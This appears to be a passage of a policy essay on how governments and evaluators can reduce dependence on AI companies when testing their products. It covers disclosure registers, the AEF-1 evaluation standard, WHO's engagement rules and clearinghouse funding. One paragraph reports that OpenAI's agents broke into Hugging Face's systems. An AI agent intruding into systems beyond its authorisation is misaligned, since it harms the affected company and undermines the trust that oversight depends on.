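Having several suppliers gives similar but limited protection. If an institute gets equally useful models from four developers, it loses a quarter of its work if one refuses to supply it. But if all four are American, a single order from Washington could stop all of its work. A government that wants protection from both risks needs suppliers in more than one country, or copies that nobody can withdraw.

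### What a joint body could publish

Where dependence remains, the partners can at least disclose it. At the scanner centre, the ministry could ask for a public record of who proposed each test plan, which proposals never reached a vote, and how much money, staff and equipment each partner contributed. The record could also include dissenting opinions and the changes each side requested to draft reports.

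Refused requests for access may be the most useful item to disclose, because outsiders cannot otherwise tell a test that found no problems from a test that never took place. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a developer give an evaluator specific reasons for every refusal. The developer could remove sensitive details from the public report, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether the missing details affected the conclusions.

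Evaluators have already published limits on what they could investigate. In the summer of 2026, staff from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They could not question the model involved or directly examine some of the relevant infrastructure data. Knowing these limits lets readers see why the investigation might have missed something, which they could not tell from a statement that only said independent experts had investigated.

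Publishing information changes little unless somebody can act on it. A parliament that learns how much a company pays could replace some of the money, and a hospital could stop buying scanners whose maker refuses tests. Under September's White House accord, auditors report their findings to a committee of each company's board. The accord does not require the findings to be published or set standards for auditors' independence, according to the National Law Review. Customers and foreign governments may therefore have to rely on what the company tells them.

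Some secrecy is justified. Canada's AI institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods but withhold details that could help someone make a weapon or bypass a model's safeguards, according to a summary by the UK AI Security Institute. A joint body could still disclose that it had withheld something and who decided to.

Disclosure also needs protection from the partners. Huawei's British examiners produced unusually frank public reports until the British government stopped publishing them. A duty to publish by set dates would be harder to abandon than a custom of publishing.

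### An experiment in which disclosure made things worse

Disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire, as Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). In their experiment, students acting as estimators guessed the value of jars of coins that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other students, acting as advisers, had better information and sent them suggestions.

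The estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when their estimator was accurate, so their interests matched. Other advisers earned more when the estimator guessed high, which gave them a reason to mislead. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore told some estimators about this conflict but not others.

| How the adviser was paid | Average suggestion | Average guess by estimators |
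|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| For high guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| For high guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure made the advice worse because advisers raised their suggestions by another $4.00 on average. Estimators became more sceptical, and the gap between the advice and their guesses grew from $3.35 to $6.02. But that $2.67 increase was too small to offset the extra exaggeration. Estimators made larger errors and earned less when they knew about the conflict, while advisers earned more.

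Advisers may have exaggerated because they expected estimators to discount the advice. They may also have felt that exaggerating was acceptable once estimators had been warned. The estimators knew which way the advice was biased but not by how much.

Estimating the value of coins is very different from running a laboratory with a foreign government. The students had little reputation to protect, and the estimators could not dismiss a bad adviser. Later experiments suggest that these conditions matter. In *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (2009), Bryan Church and Xi Kuang found that disclosure worked better when people could punish their advisers. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers avoid a conflict of interest, and those who would otherwise have had to disclose one often did.

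Sah, Loewenstein and Cain reported in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013) that people trusted an adviser less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, but felt more pressure to follow the advice, partly because refusing might look like an accusation. The pressure eased when they could decide in private. A health ministry that depends on the scanner company might feel similar pressure at a board meeting, though the experiments tested individuals, not institutions.

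These results suggest that a joint body does better to publish evidence of a company's influence than to publish warnings about it. Readers who are told only that the company paid for a report have to guess how much to discount it. If the centre also publishes the first draft and the changes the company requested, readers can see what the company tried to alter.

### The World Health Organization's public register

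The World Health Organization (WHO) works with companies and foundations that have far more money than many of its member states. In 2016 its members adopted the Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors, which covers companies, foundations, NGOs and universities. Before working with one of them, WHO staff must check its background and assess the risks, including conflicts of interest.

WHO's framework for working with outside bodies includes a public register that describes each body's aims, governance, funding and work with WHO. Member states can see more, including summaries of the background checks. The framework also bars WHO from working with the tobacco or arms industries, and generally from taking a company's money for a project if the company has a direct commercial interest in the outcome.

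WHO's evaluation office reviewed the framework in 2019 and found that the organisation had not yet fully put it into practice and that staff understood and applied it unevenly. The register was also incomplete. These problems arose partly because the system was new, but they show that a register needs staff to maintain it and someone to notice what is missing.

Even a complete register would not have reduced WHO's dependence on its funders. The Gates Foundation is publicly known to be one of the largest, and it gives most of its money for specified purposes. To reduce this dependence, member states separately agreed in 2022 to work towards covering half of WHO's core budget from compulsory contributions by 2030–31. That plan depends on governments remaining members and paying their contributions.

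Donors can also avoid a disclosure register by giving through a separate organisation. The WHO Foundation, a legally separate charity, has raised private money for WHO's work since 2020. *Who funds the WHO Foundation?*, a 2025 analysis of its first three years, found that much of the foundation's money came in large gifts from donors it did not name. Rules for a joint body should therefore cover any sister organisation that raises money for it.

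AI evaluators could have a similar register. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that many of them sign contracts with the companies whose products they test. Each entry could list those contracts, any free computing power, and how long the evaluator had access to each model. The public could see these terms, and the governments involved could also see confidential findings.

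### AEF-1 and the terms of a test

In 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, published AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluation. Under the standard, an evaluator should at least be able to ask the model open-ended questions, and ideally to examine its internal workings. The evaluator also needs enough time, and enough computing power to follow up on unexpected results.

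AEF-1 gives the evaluator control over what to test, how to test it and how to present the results, and it requires openness about methods. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that AEF-1 also addresses contingent pay, such as a fee that depends on the result. Anyone who directly owns shares in the company, or has a close relative who does, should stay out of the evaluation.

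The standard combines design with disclosure. An evaluator can use it to bargain for better terms, and readers can use it to judge a finished test. For example, a reader could reasonably doubt that SecureBio's four days with GPT-6 Astra were enough.

A single evaluator that insists on AEF-1 may lose the job to one that doesn't. If all the leading evaluators refused to work on worse terms, the company would find it harder to replace them, because few organisations do this work. Emerson would have recognised this as a coalition of weaker parties. It would be fragile, because any member could gain access by accepting worse terms, and a company with no legal duty to use an outside evaluator could release its model without one.

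Regulators could give such conditions more force. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office asked experts how independent and qualified outside evaluators should be under its code of practice (European Commission, *Call for participants*, 2026). If the office set such requirements, a company that wanted its evaluations to count in Europe would have a reason to offer acceptable terms.

AEF-1 is least useful to an institute that has no model to test. Adan and colleagues observe that the standard assumes the evaluator already has enough access for an assessment. Kenya's institute could adopt all of the standard's conditions and still be unable to run the next joint test itself.

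### A clearinghouse to accredit and pay evaluators

Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh want to stop AI companies from choosing their own auditors. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, September 2026), they propose a federal body that would accredit auditing firms, assign them to AI companies, and collect fees from those companies to fund the audits. California's expert panel later advised the state to consider assigning auditors to companies.

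Developers could avoid the fees by not joining, which could be a serious weakness. Suppose the reputation gained by joining is worth 6 to a developer and the fee is 2. A careful developer expects to lose 1 from the audit's findings, so it gains 3 by joining. A careless one expects to lose 7, so joining would leave it 3 worse off, and it stays out. The clearinghouse would then mostly audit the developers that needed auditing least. Buyers might become suspicious of those that stayed out, but only if they knew about the scheme and had other suppliers.

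*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes compulsory fees instead. A separate administrator would hold the money and assign evaluators, and neither companies nor evaluators would help run the fund. A company could object to an evaluator that had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but could not choose a replacement. If the company refused to provide information, an arbitrator could order it to do so. Otherwise the evaluator could report that there was too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so the company would gain less by withholding information.

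An industry fund would be easier to set up than a public one. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that leading companies pool their money, convened by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. If five companies paid equal shares, one that disliked a report could withdraw only a fifth of the budget. But the fund would offer little protection against a preference all five shared, such as one for shorter tests.

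The American clearinghouse would solve only part of the problem for a foreign government. It would make auditors less dependent on the companies, but Garcia and Siegel Singh themselves worry about growing partisan influence over American agencies. A British or Kenyan official would have no say in how the clearinghouse assigned auditors and no right to their reports. The ministry in the scanner example could insist that the administrator choose from evaluators in both countries and send the findings to both governments at once.

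### Fixes and what they leave behind

The table matches each source of inequality with a possible fix, the problem that would remain, and the information that would expose it.

| Source of inequality | Design fix | What remains | What disclosure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats and votes | A veto for each partner, or a neutral tie-breaker | Deadlock still suits the partner that can wait | Dissents, and who appointed the neutral member |
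| Money | Compulsory pooled fees or an endowment | Late payment, inflation and disputes over the rate | Each partner's share, including free services |
| Agenda | A right to put proposals to a vote | Drafting a good proposal takes expertise | Who proposed each item, and which were dropped |
| Knowledge | Independent engineers paid from common funds | The maker still knows its product best | Who wrote each test and changed each draft |
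| Parallel sister organisations | A right to repeat tests and keep the data | The richer sister runs more tests | Who ran each test, and which results stayed private |
| Possession of the product | Access by law or contract, and copies to keep | The maker can delay the newest version | Versions supplied, dates and refused requests |
| Outside option | Exit penalties, or more suppliers for the weaker partner | The stronger partner may decline to join | Exit terms, and any testing moved elsewhere |
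| Home state's orders | Advance notice, and suppliers in several countries | A new order can still stop access | The date, scope and legal basis of each restriction |

A weaker partner probably can't get all of these fixes at once. Suppose the company gains 11 units from taking part in the scanner centre. Guaranteed access would reduce that gain by 4, compulsory fees by 5, an exit penalty by 3 and full disclosure by 1. These total 13, more than the company gains, so it would refuse to join. The ministry could drop the exit penalty, which would lower the total to 10, and the company would accept. If a law let only members sell scanners in the country, taking part would be worth more to the company and the ministry could ask for all four.
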